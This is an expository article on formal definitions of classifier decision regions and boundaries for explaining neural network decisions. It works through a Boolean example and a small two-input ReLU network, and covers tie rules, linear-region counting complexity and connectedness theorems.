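# Formal models of classifier decision regions and boundaries for explaining neural network decisions

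## What does it mean to describe a classifier as a map from features to classes?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something, such as a patient's test results or the pixels of an image, and gives it one class from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers set during training. People cannot read the reasons for a decision off those numbers, so the field of explainable AI tries to supply them. Two of its best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, do this without any guarantee. LIME approximates the classifier with a simple linear model, and SHAP gives each input feature an importance score based on averages over many inputs. A stricter line of work treats the classifier as a mathematical function and an explanation as a claim about that function, which a computer can prove or refute. *Logic-Based Explainability*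 (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates this work to 2018 and 2019.

The geometric picture behind this description is standard in pattern recognition. *Decision Boundaries*, a short introduction to the subject, describes a classifier as dividing the space of possible inputs into volumes, with one category for all the points in each volume. In the textbook *Deep Learning*, Bishop and Bishop (2024) describe each input as belonging to exactly one class, so that the input space is divided into "decision regions". Formal work on explanation uses the same picture and defines each part of it explicitly.

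### Features and the feature space

A feature is one property of the input, and its domain is the set of values it can take. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) sorts features by whether their values have an order. Cholesterol level is numerical. A pain rating of none, mild or severe is ordinal, because its values have an order but no fixed distances between them. Blood type is categorical, because its values have no natural order. Domains can also be finite or continuous, and sometimes the modeller chooses which. *Slice and Explain* (2026) treats the brightness of a pixel as a real number between 0 and 255, although an ordinary greyscale image file stores only whole numbers in that range.

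The feature space, 𝔽, contains every combination of allowed values. With m features whose domains are D1, …, Dm, it is the product

𝔽 = D1 × D2 × … × Dm,

and a point of it is a list x = (x1, …, xm) with one value from each domain. Products grow quickly. Three yes-or-no features give 8 points. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, so with 256 brightness values per pixel the feature space has about 10^1888 points, nearly all of which look like noise.

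A product also includes combinations of feature values that never occur in the world. Neural networks need numbers as inputs, so programmers often turn blood type into four yes-or-no features, one for each type. Those four features have 16 combinations, but only four describe a real blood type. A statement about the whole feature space also covers the other twelve, which can make it stricter than necessary. Ignatiev and colleagues point to extensions of the theory that use background knowledge to restrict the allowed combinations.

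*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) requires the domain of a continuous feature to be a closed interval with finite ends. The paper's reason is that a network trains on finitely many examples, which cover a finite range, and behaves unpredictably far outside that range.

### The classification function and its regions

Let 𝒦 = {c1, …, ck} be the finite set of classes. The classification function κ: 𝔽 → 𝒦 (kappa) assigns exactly one class to every point of the feature space 𝔽. Labbaf and colleagues collect the parts into the tuple (ℱ, 𝒟, 𝔽, 𝒦, κ), whose entries are the set of features, their domains, the feature space, the set of classes and the classification function. Other authors drop 𝒟 because the feature space already fixes the domains.

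An instance is a pair (s, c), where s is a point and c = κ(s) is the class that the classifier gives it, which may be wrong. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that developers usually estimate κ from sample points whose correct class they know. After training, the definitions do not use the correct classes. If a network labels a healthy patient "high risk", the formal model records "high risk", and an explanation of that decision describes the network's behaviour, not the patient's health.

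The class region of c is the set of all inputs that receive c:

𝔽_c = {x ∈ 𝔽 : κ(x) = c}.

Labbaf and colleagues call it the "class space". Because κ is total, meaning that it has a value at every point, each x lies in the region of its class κ(x), so the regions together cover the feature space. Regions of different classes cannot overlap, because a point in both would have two classes, and a function has only one value at each point.

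Some classifiers abstain when they are unsure. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, treat rejection as a class of its own, so the classifier is still a total function from features to classes. Their linear classifier computes a score for each input and compares it with two thresholds. It assigns class +1 above the upper threshold, −1 below the lower one, and 0, the reject class, otherwise. Asking why the classifier rejected an input then has the same form as asking why it assigned any other class.

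Authors differ slightly on what to assume about empty regions. Ignatiev and colleagues require κ to be surjective, which means that every class has at least one point, as do Labbaf and colleagues. Marques-Silva requires only that κ not be constant. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two classes, but with ten classes, a non-constant function could leave eight regions empty. The weaker condition ensures that for any class c, some input falls outside it, so there is always something for an explanation of c to rule out. The stronger condition also ensures that every class has at least one decision to explain. A network's architecture does not guarantee this, since it can include an output for a class that the network never predicts anywhere in the feature space. Finding one example input for each class is enough to show that κ is surjective.

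The definitions also apply to classifiers other than neural networks. Ignatiev and colleagues use them for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees too. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, treat a rule about sequences of events as a classifier. In their example, the rule is that a delivery robot must charge immediately after every low-battery signal. Each feature records whether a certain event happened at a certain step, and the class records whether the whole sequence obeys the rule.

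### A classifier small enough to list in full

When the feature space is finite, a table with one row for each point can in principle define κ, and each row is an instance. Ignatiev and colleagues use a classifier with three yes-or-no features whose class is 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 holds, and 0 otherwise. We call this the Boolean example.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | κ(x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
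| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The region of class 0 has three points, (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0), and the region of class 1 has the other five. The example instance is (1,0,0), with class 0.

A formal explanation of why (1,0,0) gets class 0 picks out a set of inputs that contains (1,0,0) and asserts that every input in the set has the same class. For example, the set could be the inputs with x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. The table gives class 0 to both of these inputs, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), so the assertion is true, and those two values determine the class whatever x1 is. The same assertion about all inputs with x3 = 0 is false, because (1,1,0) has class 1. An abductive explanation, roughly a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the class, is one way to choose the set of inputs. An importance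 score, such as 0.4 for x3, does not specify which inputs share the class of (1,0,0), so no input could be a counterexample to it.

### From scores to classes in a ReLU network

Eight rows are easy to check by eye. The 10^1888 rows of the MNIST feature space are out of reach, and a continuous feature space has infinitely many points. A neural network gives κ by a calculation instead, which Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, set out layer by layer. The input layer holds the feature values. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every value a1, …, an from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, its bias:

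z = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b.

A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) passes on max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The neuron is active when z is above zero and inactive otherwise. The output layer has one neuron per class and does not apply the ReLU, so its sums can be negative. These sums are the class scores, or logits, and κ(x) is the class with the highest score. One of the networks that Labbaf and colleagues trained predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical features, using a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and two classes, high and low risk.

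During training, developers usually add a softmax at the end of the network, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Labbaf and colleagues leave it out, as does *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026), because it does not change which class scores highest and so does not change the class regions. For instance, scores of 0.5 and 0.7 become about 0.45 and 0.55, in the same order.

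If two classes share the highest score, "the class with the highest score" does not name one class, so the definition needs a tie rule to make κ a function. In a two-class example, Labbaf and colleagues choose c1 whenever its score is greater than or equal to that of c2. Software has a tie rule too. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, *torch.argmax* returns the position of the first maximal value, so a tie goes to whichever class comes earlier in the output layer.

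### The running network

The second example is a ReLU network with two inputs, small enough to draw. Call it the running network. Its features x1 and x2 both have the domain [0, 2], so the feature space is a square of area 4. It has two hidden neurons,

h1 = max(0, x1 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x2 − 1),

and two classes. The class is "high" if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5 and otherwise "low". To put this in terms of scores, let the score of "low" be the constant 0.5 and the score of "high" be h1 + h2, and give ties to "low".

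At the point (1.5, 1), the hidden values are 0.5 and 0, both scores equal 0.5, and the tie rule makes the class "low". PyTorch gives this result if the programmer lists "low" first, but the same weights give "high" if "high" is listed first. Ties can also fill a whole area. If the constant score of "low" were 0, both scores would be 0 wherever x1 and x2 are at most 1, and the tie rule would decide the class in that quarter of the feature space.

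Proofs about the network must also account for the tie rule. In their survey of formal explanation, Kolárik and colleagues translate "the class is not c" into the formula "some other class has a strictly higher score". This is correct for "low" in the running network, where "not low" means h1 + h2 > 0.5. It is slightly wrong for "high", because "not high" becomes h1 + h2 < 0.5, which leaves out the ties. A program that used this formula would find no counterexample to the claim that every input with x1 ≥ 1.5 is "high", even though (1.5, 1) is "low". Replacing "strictly higher" with "at least as high" wherever the tie rule favours the other class fixes the error. Fernandes and Rocha have a similar but safer mismatch. Their classifier rejects inputs whose score lies exactly on a threshold, but their definition of an explanation for rejection requires scores strictly between the thresholds.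 The definition is slightly stricter than necessary, so it never certifies a false claim.

The regions of the running network follow from checking which hidden neurons are active:

- If x1 and x2 are both at most 1, both hidden values are 0 and the class is "low". This part has area 1.
- If only x1 is above 1, the class is "low" as long as x1 ≤ 1.5. The same holds for x2 with the roles exchanged. Each of these two strips has area 0.5.
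- If both are above 1, the sum h1 + h2 equals x1 + x2 − 2, so the class is "low" as long as x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5. This adds a triangle of area 0.125.

The class "low" is the part of the square where x1 ≤ 1.5, x2 ≤ 1.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5. This region is a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1), (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and an area of 2.125. The class "high" is the rest of the square, an L-shaped band along the top and right sides with an area of 1.875.

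The running example for this network is the instance (1.3, 1.4). Its hidden values are 0.3 and 0.4, so "high" scores 0.7 against 0.5 for "low", and the class is "high". Neither value is enough by itself to produce this class. If x1 stays at 1.3 but x2 is 1 or less, the hidden values sum to 0.3, and if x2 stays at 1.4 but x1 is 1 or less, they sum to 0.4, so the class is "low" in both cases. The point lies just past the slanted side of the pentagon, where both features add to the score for "high".

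## Where exactly does one class end and another begin?

In the running network, "low" and "high" meet along the broken line through (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1), (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5). All the usual definitions of a decision boundary give this line. Some use only the classes and put the boundary where the class changes, while others put it where two scores are equal. The two kinds of definition often agree, but they can differ when scores tie over a whole area, or when a third class scores higher than the two that tie. Discrete features cause problems for both.

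### Where the class changes

Labbaf and colleagues define class boundaries using topology. A point is on the topological boundary of a set if every ball around it, however small, contains a point in the set and a point outside it. The boundary of a class is the topological boundary of its class region, and the decision boundary is the union of all the class boundaries. For example, the point (1.5, 0.5) of the running network is on the decision boundary. The tie rule makes it "low", but raising x1 by any amount makes it "high", so every ball around it contains points of both classes.

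The balls contain only points of the feature space. If they also contained points outside the square, the left and bottom sides of the pentagon would be part of the boundary of "low", even though the class does not change there.

A set is closed if it contains all of its boundary points and open if it contains none of them, so every point of an open set has some ball around it that stays inside the set. In the running network, ties go to "low", so "low" is closed and "high" is open. Assigning ties to "high" would reverse this without moving the boundary line. Because "high" is open, a "low" input has no nearest "high" input. For example, if we start from (1.2, 0.5) and raise x1, every value above 1.5 gives "high", but there is no smallest number above 1.5.

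With more than two classes, a region can include part of its boundary and exclude the rest. PyTorch's rule assigns ties to the earlier class, so the first class has a closed region and the last class has an open one. The region of any class in between includes the boundary it shares with later classes but not the boundary it shares with earlier ones.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the boundary one pair of classes at a time. Their aim is to say when a network can be split into smaller components without changing its decisions. An input x is on the boundary between classes i and j if, for every ε > 0, there is an input x′ closer to x than ε such that

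{κ(x), κ(x′)} = {i, j}.

If x is on the boundary between two classes, an arbitrarily small change to x can switch the prediction from one class to the other. The full decision boundary is the union of these boundaries over all pairs of classes.

This union always equals the set that Labbaf and colleagues define. Suppose x has class a and lies on the topological boundary of some class region. Then every ball around x contains a point whose class is not a. Since there are only finitely many classes, some class b other than a appears in every ball around x, which puts x on the boundary between a and b. Conversely, if arbitrarily small changes to x switch its class from a to b, every ball around x contains points inside and outside the region of a.

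Under the definition of Lee and colleagues, a point on the boundary between two classes must itself have one of those classes, so the boundary can be empty even when only a single point separates them. Take a single feature x between −1 and 1, and three classes A, B and C with scores 0, x and −x. B has the highest score when x is positive, and C has the highest when x is negative. At x = 0 all three tie, and the tie rule gives A. The boundary between B and C is therefore empty, because the only point that could be on it has class A. The union of the pairwise boundaries still contains 0, because 0 is on the boundary between A and B and on the one between A and C.

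Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, get the same boundary by defining the interior first. The "decision interior" is all points that have a ball of a single class around them, and the boundary is all other points. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) instead divides the space into pieces. Neighbouring pieces must have different classes, though one class may have several pieces, and the decision boundary consists of the pieces' boundaries.

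### Where two scores are equal

Researchers who measure the distance and curvature of boundaries usually work with scores. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write fi and fj for the scores of two classes and define the boundary between them as

Bij = {x : fi(x) = fj(x)}.

*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same definition and describes the classifier as "confused" about the inputs in this set. That description is reasonable for two classes but may not fit when there are three. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two classes tie, but the third is much more probable, and a small change to the input does not alter the predicted class.

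Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, exclude such points by requiring the tied classes to have the highest probability. They call the remaining points the active boundary. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), which is about language models, have the same requirement. Comparing probabilities instead of scores makes no difference, because the softmax preserves both order and ties.

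Inactive ties can outnumber active ones. With three classes, the probabilities that give the first two equal values form a line from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The tie is active only as far as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a third of the way along. Paiton and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude inactive ties, but their experiments avoid them by starting from a correctly classified image and searching for the place where its class changes, which is always an active tie.

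Scores also show that a boundary's bends come from the hidden layers. *Decision Potential Surface* derives that a tie between two classes is normally a flat surface in the space of last-hidden-layer values, because the output layer has no ReLU. In the running network, this surface is the line h1 + h2 = 0.5. The slanted side of the pentagon maps onto the segment of this line from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). The whole vertical side maps to the single point (0.5, 0), because h2 is 0 all along it, and the horizontal side maps to (0, 0.5).

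### When ties and class changes disagree

If the scores are continuous functions of the input, as they are in a ReLU network, the class can change only at an active tie, where two or more classes share the highest score. Suppose x has class a and inputs of class b lie arbitrarily close to it. At each of those inputs, b scores at least as high as a, so by continuity the same is true at x. But a has the highest score at x, so b's score there must equal a's.

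The reverse is false, because a tie can occur where the class does not change. We can show this by changing only the constant score of "low" in the running network.

| Score of "low" | Where the scores tie | Topological boundary if ties go to "low" | Topological boundary if ties go to "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | the broken line | the broken line | the broken line |
| 0 | the whole unit square, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | the square's inner edge, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) | none: every input is "high" |
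| 2 | the corner (2, 2) | none: every input is "low" | the corner (2, 2) |

With a score of 0, a point such as (0.5, 0.5) is an active tie, but all the inputs near it have the same class. With a score of 2, "high" can tie at (2, 2) but never score higher. In both cases, the tie rule determines whether a boundary exists, as well as which class the boundary points belong to.

Bell and colleagues present the set of ties and the set of points outside the decision interior as equivalent definitions. The middle row of the table is a counterexample, because the ties fill an area of 1 and the topological boundary has zero area.

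Breaking ties at random does not fix this. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* says that, in practice, a boundary point is assigned one of its tied classes at random. In the unit square, the same input could then be "low" on one run and "high" on the next, so κ would no longer be a function. If the program drew once for each input and kept the result, every ball in the square would almost certainly contain both classes, so the topological boundary would fill the square too.

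Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, determine how often this happens for a ReLU network F with a single output and a threshold t. Their two regions are the inputs with F(x) < t and those with F(x) > t. Inputs with F(x) = t belong to neither region, so no tie rule is needed. A two-class network fits this set-up if F is the difference between the two scores and t is 0.

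A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces and is linear on each. If F is not constant on any piece, edge or corner that touches the tie set F(x) = t, then the tie set cuts through the pieces it meets, with F above t on one side and below t on the other. Every tie therefore has points of both classes arbitrarily close to it, so the tie set is exactly the topological boundary of each region. The condition can fail only if t equals the value of F on a piece, edge or corner where F is constant. There are finitely many of these, so the condition holds for all but finitely many thresholds.

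For the running network, F is h1 + h2 and the threshold is the constant score of "low", 0.5. The only exceptional threshold on the whole plane is 0, and the edges and corners of the feature space introduce two more, 1 and 2. Since 0.5 is not one of these, this proves that the definitions agree at that threshold.

Trained weights rarely take exceptional values by chance, but a design choice can produce them. If the output layer has no biases, every class scores exactly 0 wherever all the neurons in the last hidden layer are inactive, so all the classes tie throughout that region, if any such region exists. Grigsby and Lindsey remark that ReLU often produces quite degenerate functions.

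### Discrete features

In the Boolean example, any two different inputs are at least 1 apart. A ball of radius 0.5 around an input contains only that input, so it cannot contain two classes. Every class region is therefore both open and closed, and its topological boundary is empty. The boundary defined by Lee and colleagues is also empty. Labbaf and colleagues allow discrete domains, but their decision boundary is empty too when the whole feature space is discrete.

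The problem is less obvious when a feature space mixes continuous and discrete features. Suppose a classifier uses cholesterol level and whether the patient smokes, and predicts "high risk" for all smokers and no one else. Changing the cholesterol level never changes the class, and no small change turns a non-smoker into a smoker, so the topological boundary is empty even though both classes occur.

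Ties in the scores do not help much in locating the boundary, because scores that produce the same classes can have different ties. In the Boolean example, suppose class 1 has the score x1 + x2 + 2x3 and class 0 has the constant score 1.5. No input then produces a tie. If the constant is 2 and ties go to class 1, all eight inputs keep their classes, but (0,0,1) and (1,1,0) are now ties.

The natural replacement for small balls is a set of neighbouring inputs, usually those that differ in one feature. The eight inputs of the Boolean example are the corners of a cube, and its twelve edges join the neighbours. Five edges join different classes:

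- (0,0,0) and (0,0,1)
- (0,1,0) and (0,1,1)
- (0,1,0) and (1,1,0)
- (1,0,0) and (1,0,1)
- (1,0,0) and (1,1,0)

Here the boundary consists of edges rather than single points. Each edge joins two inputs in different classes, so there is no need to decide which class the boundary belongs to. The example instance (1,0,0) is on two of these edges, because changing x2 alone or x3 alone changes its class, while changing x1 alone does not. The input (1,1,1) is on none of them. If x1, x2 and x3 could take any value from 0 to 1, the scores with the constant 1.5 would tie on a flat surface through the cube, and that surface would cut exactly these five edges.

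The modeller chooses what counts as a neighbour. For the pain rating, one might allow only steps from none to mild and from mild to severe, while any blood type can be a neighbour of any other. If four yes-or-no features encode blood type, changing the type means changing two of them at once. Changing only one produces a combination that describes no blood type, so a boundary built from single-feature changes would miss every change of type.

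### What each definition lets one state and prove

The topological definition uses only the classes, so it applies even to classifiers whose scores are hidden or don't exist. Under this definition, if the feature space is made of intervals, any straight line between two inputs of different classes must cross the boundary. One can find a crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends have different classes. In the running network, (1, 1.4) is "low" and (1.3, 1.4) is "high". The midpoint, x1 = 1.15, is "high", the next, 1.075, is "low", and the search converges to x1 = 1.1. Lee and colleagues use this method to generate inputs close to the boundary.

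Bell and colleagues measure stability by adding normally distributed noise to an input and usually requiring that at least 70% of the noisy copies keep its class. Every point off the boundary passes if the noise is small enough, because it has a ball of a single class around it and small noise almost never leaves that ball. Points on the boundary can fail however small the noise is. In the running network, only about half of the noisy copies of (1.5, 0.5) stay "low", and only about three eighths of those of the corner (1.5, 1) do.

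The boundary between classes i and j satisfies the equation fi = fj, so we can study it with calculus. The difference fi − fj is zero all along the boundary, so its gradient, where it exists and is not zero, is perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient of a single score need not be, because that score can change along the boundary. With three classes, for example, the probabilities (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are both on the boundary between the first two. Measuring curvature also requires second derivatives. The curvature of a ReLU boundary is undefined at its corners and zero elsewhere, so Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, a smoother function, for their curvature measurements.

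Restricting the equation to active ties allows proofs about real changes of class. Panahi and colleagues study an idealised problem with two equally common classes, each a round normal distribution of the same width. They prove that the best possible classifier's probabilities are most sensitive to small input changes at points exactly on the boundary. This is not true of every network output, since standard cross-entropy training on the same problem produces a logit that is equally sensitive everywhere. With three or more classes, the boundary can be a local minimum of the probabilities' sensitivity.

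Lee and colleagues use the definition by small changes to compare a network with a version assembled from smaller components. They consider all inputs within a distance τ of the original network's boundary. If the two versions disagree on at most a share ε of those inputs, and the inputs farther away on which they disagree have a total probability of at most δ, then the overall chance of disagreement is at most ε + δ. The δ term matters because a replacement could match the network in the running example everywhere near the broken line and still classify a small disc around (0, 0) as "high", an error that would count only toward δ.

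Lee and colleagues cannot compute the distance to the boundary directly, so they use the margin, the highest score minus the second highest, and treat inputs with a small margin as close to the boundary. For the instance (1.3, 1.4), the margin is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But a small margin does not guarantee that a boundary is near. If "low" had a constant score of −0.01, "high" would win everywhere and there would be no boundary, yet every input in the unit square would have a margin of only 0.01. The paper also states a bound on the gap between disagreement in a sample of low-margin inputs and disagreement near the true boundary. Its proof treats the two groups as interchangeable, but they may not be, as this example shows.

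## What shapes do the class regions of neural networks have?

The class regions of a ReLU network always have flat sides, like the pentagon in the running network. Networks differ in whether a region is in one piece, how close its boundary comes to a typical input, and how sharply the boundary bends. Researchers have proved theorems about whether the regions of narrow networks are in one piece, but they mostly rely on measurements to study the boundary's distance from inputs and how sharply it bends.

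### Why the sides are flat

If we fix which hidden neurons are active, every hidden neuron outputs either zero or a linear formula plus a constant. Substituting each layer's formulas into the next gives each class score as a linear formula of the input plus a constant. All inputs with the same pattern of active neurons share these formulas. The running network has two hidden neurons and therefore four patterns.

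| Active neurons | Piece of the square | h1 + h2 | Where the scores tie | Part that is "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | nowhere | all of it |
| h1 only | x1 > 1, x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − 1 | x1 = 1.5 | x1 ≤ 1.5 |
| h2 only | x1 ≤ 1, x2 > 1 | x2 − 1 | x2 = 1.5 | x2 ≤ 1.5 |
| both | x1 > 1, x2 > 1 | x1 + x2 − 2 | x1 + x2 = 2.5 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5 |

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive where its sum is zero. The points where the sum is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In the running example, the hyperplanes are the lines x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. A network's first-layer hyperplanes together divide the input space into convex polyhedra.

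In deeper layers the cuts bend, as Gaines and Bi describe in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026). A second-layer neuron's sum is linear on each piece made by the first layer, so within a piece the neuron switches along a flat surface. Its formula changes in the next piece, so the surface continues at another angle. In one of their drawings, three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven pieces. A second-layer neuron then switches along a closed ring of six line segments, which splits six of the pieces in two, giving 13 in total. Since every cut is flat within the piece it splits, the new pieces are also convex polyhedra, however many layers follow.

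Within one piece, the condition that class c scores at least as high as class j is a linear inequality. The inputs of class c in that piece satisfy one such inequality for every other class, so they form a smaller convex polyhedron, and the tie rule determines which of its sides belong to it. The whole class region is the union of these polyhedra. In the running example, the region for "low" consists of a square, two rectangles and a triangle, which happen to fit together into a convex pentagon. The parts of "high" are also convex, but together they form an L shape, which is not convex.

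Inside each piece, the points where two classes' scores tie satisfy a single linear equation, so the boundary between the classes is flat unless the scores are equal throughout the piece. With three or more classes, several flat sections can meet inside a piece. Otherwise, the boundary can bend only where a neuron switches. In the running example, the boundary bends at (1.5, 1), on the line x2 = 1, and at (1, 1.5), on the line x1 = 1.

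### How many pieces there are

For one hidden layer there is a formula. If n hyperplanes in d dimensions are in general position, which means roughly that no two are parallel and no more than d meet at a point, they cut the space into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Hyperplanes in special positions make fewer. For the running network this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For the heart-attack network, with 13 features and 50 hidden neurons, it gives about 527 billion, though some of those pieces may lie outside the feature space.

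Extra layers add many more pieces. Gaines and Bi trained networks with five inputs and 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The networks had about 6,900 pieces with one hidden layer and about 5 million on average with four.

A network with many pieces can have simple class regions. If the constant score of "low" in the running network were 2, the network would still have four pieces, but it would classify every input as "low".

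The count also depends on the definition of a piece. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) collects six definitions of a linear region that can give different counts for the same network. Two of them use the pattern of active neurons, and the other four use only the function that the network computes. For example, if we add a third hidden neuron, max(0, x1 − 0.5), to the running network with a weight of zero in the output layer, there are now six patterns, but the function is unchanged and has four linear regions. Class regions depend only on the function, so counting patterns can overstate the number of polyhedra needed to describe them.

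Counting a network's linear regions exactly is hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of counting problems that probably have none. Checking whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region is much easier, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

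With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and builds a network with n inputs. The network's output is zero everywhere except in small boxes around the combinations of 0s and 1s that make the formula true. If no combination does, the output is zero everywhere and there is one linear region. Otherwise there are at least two. A fast way to tell these cases apart would therefore also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

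A third hidden layer makes it hard even to estimate the number of linear regions. Under one of the four definitions, the network's output can be shaped so that each combination of values that makes the formula true adds exactly 2^n linear regions. The network then has one region if the formula can't be true and at least 2^n + 1 if it can, so even a very rough estimate would be enough to tell whether the formula can be true.

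### Listing the pieces

A program can list all the pieces without trying every pattern by moving from each piece to its neighbours. Gaines and Bi's program starts from any input, records which neurons are active and builds one inequality for each neuron. Many of these inequalities do not form sides of the piece, so the program solves a small optimisation problem for each one to find those that do. Crossing a side switches one neuron, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring piece. The program repeats this until it finds no new pieces.

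This produced complete lists for the networks with about 5 million pieces. For an MNIST classifier, Gaines and Bi listed only the pieces made by the last three layers, which have eight neurons each and take five numbers from the earlier layers as input. They stopped the search at 8 million pieces for two larger networks. One predicts house prices from 8 features and has 128 hidden neurons. The other consists of the last two layers, with 64 neurons each, of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. None of these lists covers the pixel space of an image classifier.

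Gaines and Bi also prove that the pieces have few sides on average. The average number of neighbours is at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs. This holds for any number of neurons and for all but a negligible set of weights. In the running network, the limit is four and each piece has two neighbours. But pieces that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so the average probably understates how complicated the pieces around real inputs are.

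*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists a network's pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools, in order to prove that control systems are stable. The next layer divides each piece separately, so many processors can work at once without a shared list. The program also handles hyperplanes in special positions. One example network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons has only 16 pieces, the number that eight lines through a single point would make, whereas eight lines in general position would make 37. The speedup is large, but the three additional layers in the networks of Gaines and Bi multiplied the number of pieces by about 730.

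### Can a class region have separate parts?

A union of polyhedra can be connected, so that a path inside it joins any two of its points, or it can consist of separate parts. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every class region is connected if the network meets these conditions:

- The inputs range over the whole of d-dimensional space.
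- The first hidden layer has at most d neurons, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, which here means that no neuron's weights are a combination of the weights of other neurons in its layer.
- The activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its values include every real number.

For networks with a single hidden layer, the theorem also covers activation functions that do not take every real value, such as the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1.

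The proof works backwards from the output. In the space of last-hidden-layer values, each class region is defined by linear inequalities, so it is convex and therefore connected. The conditions ensure that a connected set stays connected when traced back through a layer. This can fail if a layer is wider than the one before it, because the layer's possible outputs then lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and a connected region can meet that surface in two separate places.

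ReLU does not meet the last condition, because it is constant for negative sums and never gives a negative value. Leaky ReLU meets it because it multiplies negative sums by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network that meets all the other conditions, but in which a band of the second class cuts the first class's region in two. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. When x1 = 0, it gives the first class if x2 is below 1 or above 4, and the second class if x2 is between 1 and 4.

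This could not happen with a single hidden layer that has at most d neurons and full rank. We can change the sums in such a layer independently of each other. Raising a negative sum to zero doesn't change the ReLU's output or the class, so we can stay in a class region while moving from any of its points to one where no sum is negative. The class scores are linear where no sum is negative, so that part of the region is convex and the whole region is connected. In the running network, both classes would therefore be connected even if x1 and x2 could take any real values.

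A weaker theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that every connected part of a class region extends to infinity if no layer, including the output layer, has more than d neurons and the activation function is either ReLU or continuous and strictly monotonic. No part of a class region in such a network can therefore be completely surrounded by other classes. In the two-layer counterexample, both parts of the first class's region do extend to infinity.

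These theorems are about unbounded space, but the feature spaces in formal explanation are usually bounded, and a connected region can split into separate parts when we restrict it to a box. Beise and colleagues give an example in which the first layer rotates the input by 45 degrees. We can build a similar example from the running network. If we let x1 and x2 take any values and rotate the plane until the "low" region is a wedge pointing upwards, "high" covers everything above and beside the wedge. A feature space whose top edge is below the tip of the wedge then contains two separate parts of "high", one on each side.

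Many networks are too wide for the theorems to apply. The heart-attack network has 50 hidden neurons for 13 features. Even one extra neuron can allow a class region to have separate parts. Nguyen and colleagues trained leaky ReLU networks on a problem with two inputs, and one class's region was disconnected in the network with three hidden neurons.

They also tested what a narrow network does when the correct region has separate parts. They rotated one image of the digit 1 and labeled rotations of up to 5 degrees either way "red" and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees either way "blue". The network had 784 hidden neurons, as many as there were pixels, and it classified all the training images correctly. By the theorem, its blue region had to be connected, so some path of blue images had to lead around the red ones. They found such a path, and it passed through images that a person would label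 red but that the network confidently classified as blue. They checked 10,000 points along each of the path's two straight sections, which leaves small gaps, but the theorem guarantees that a path exists.

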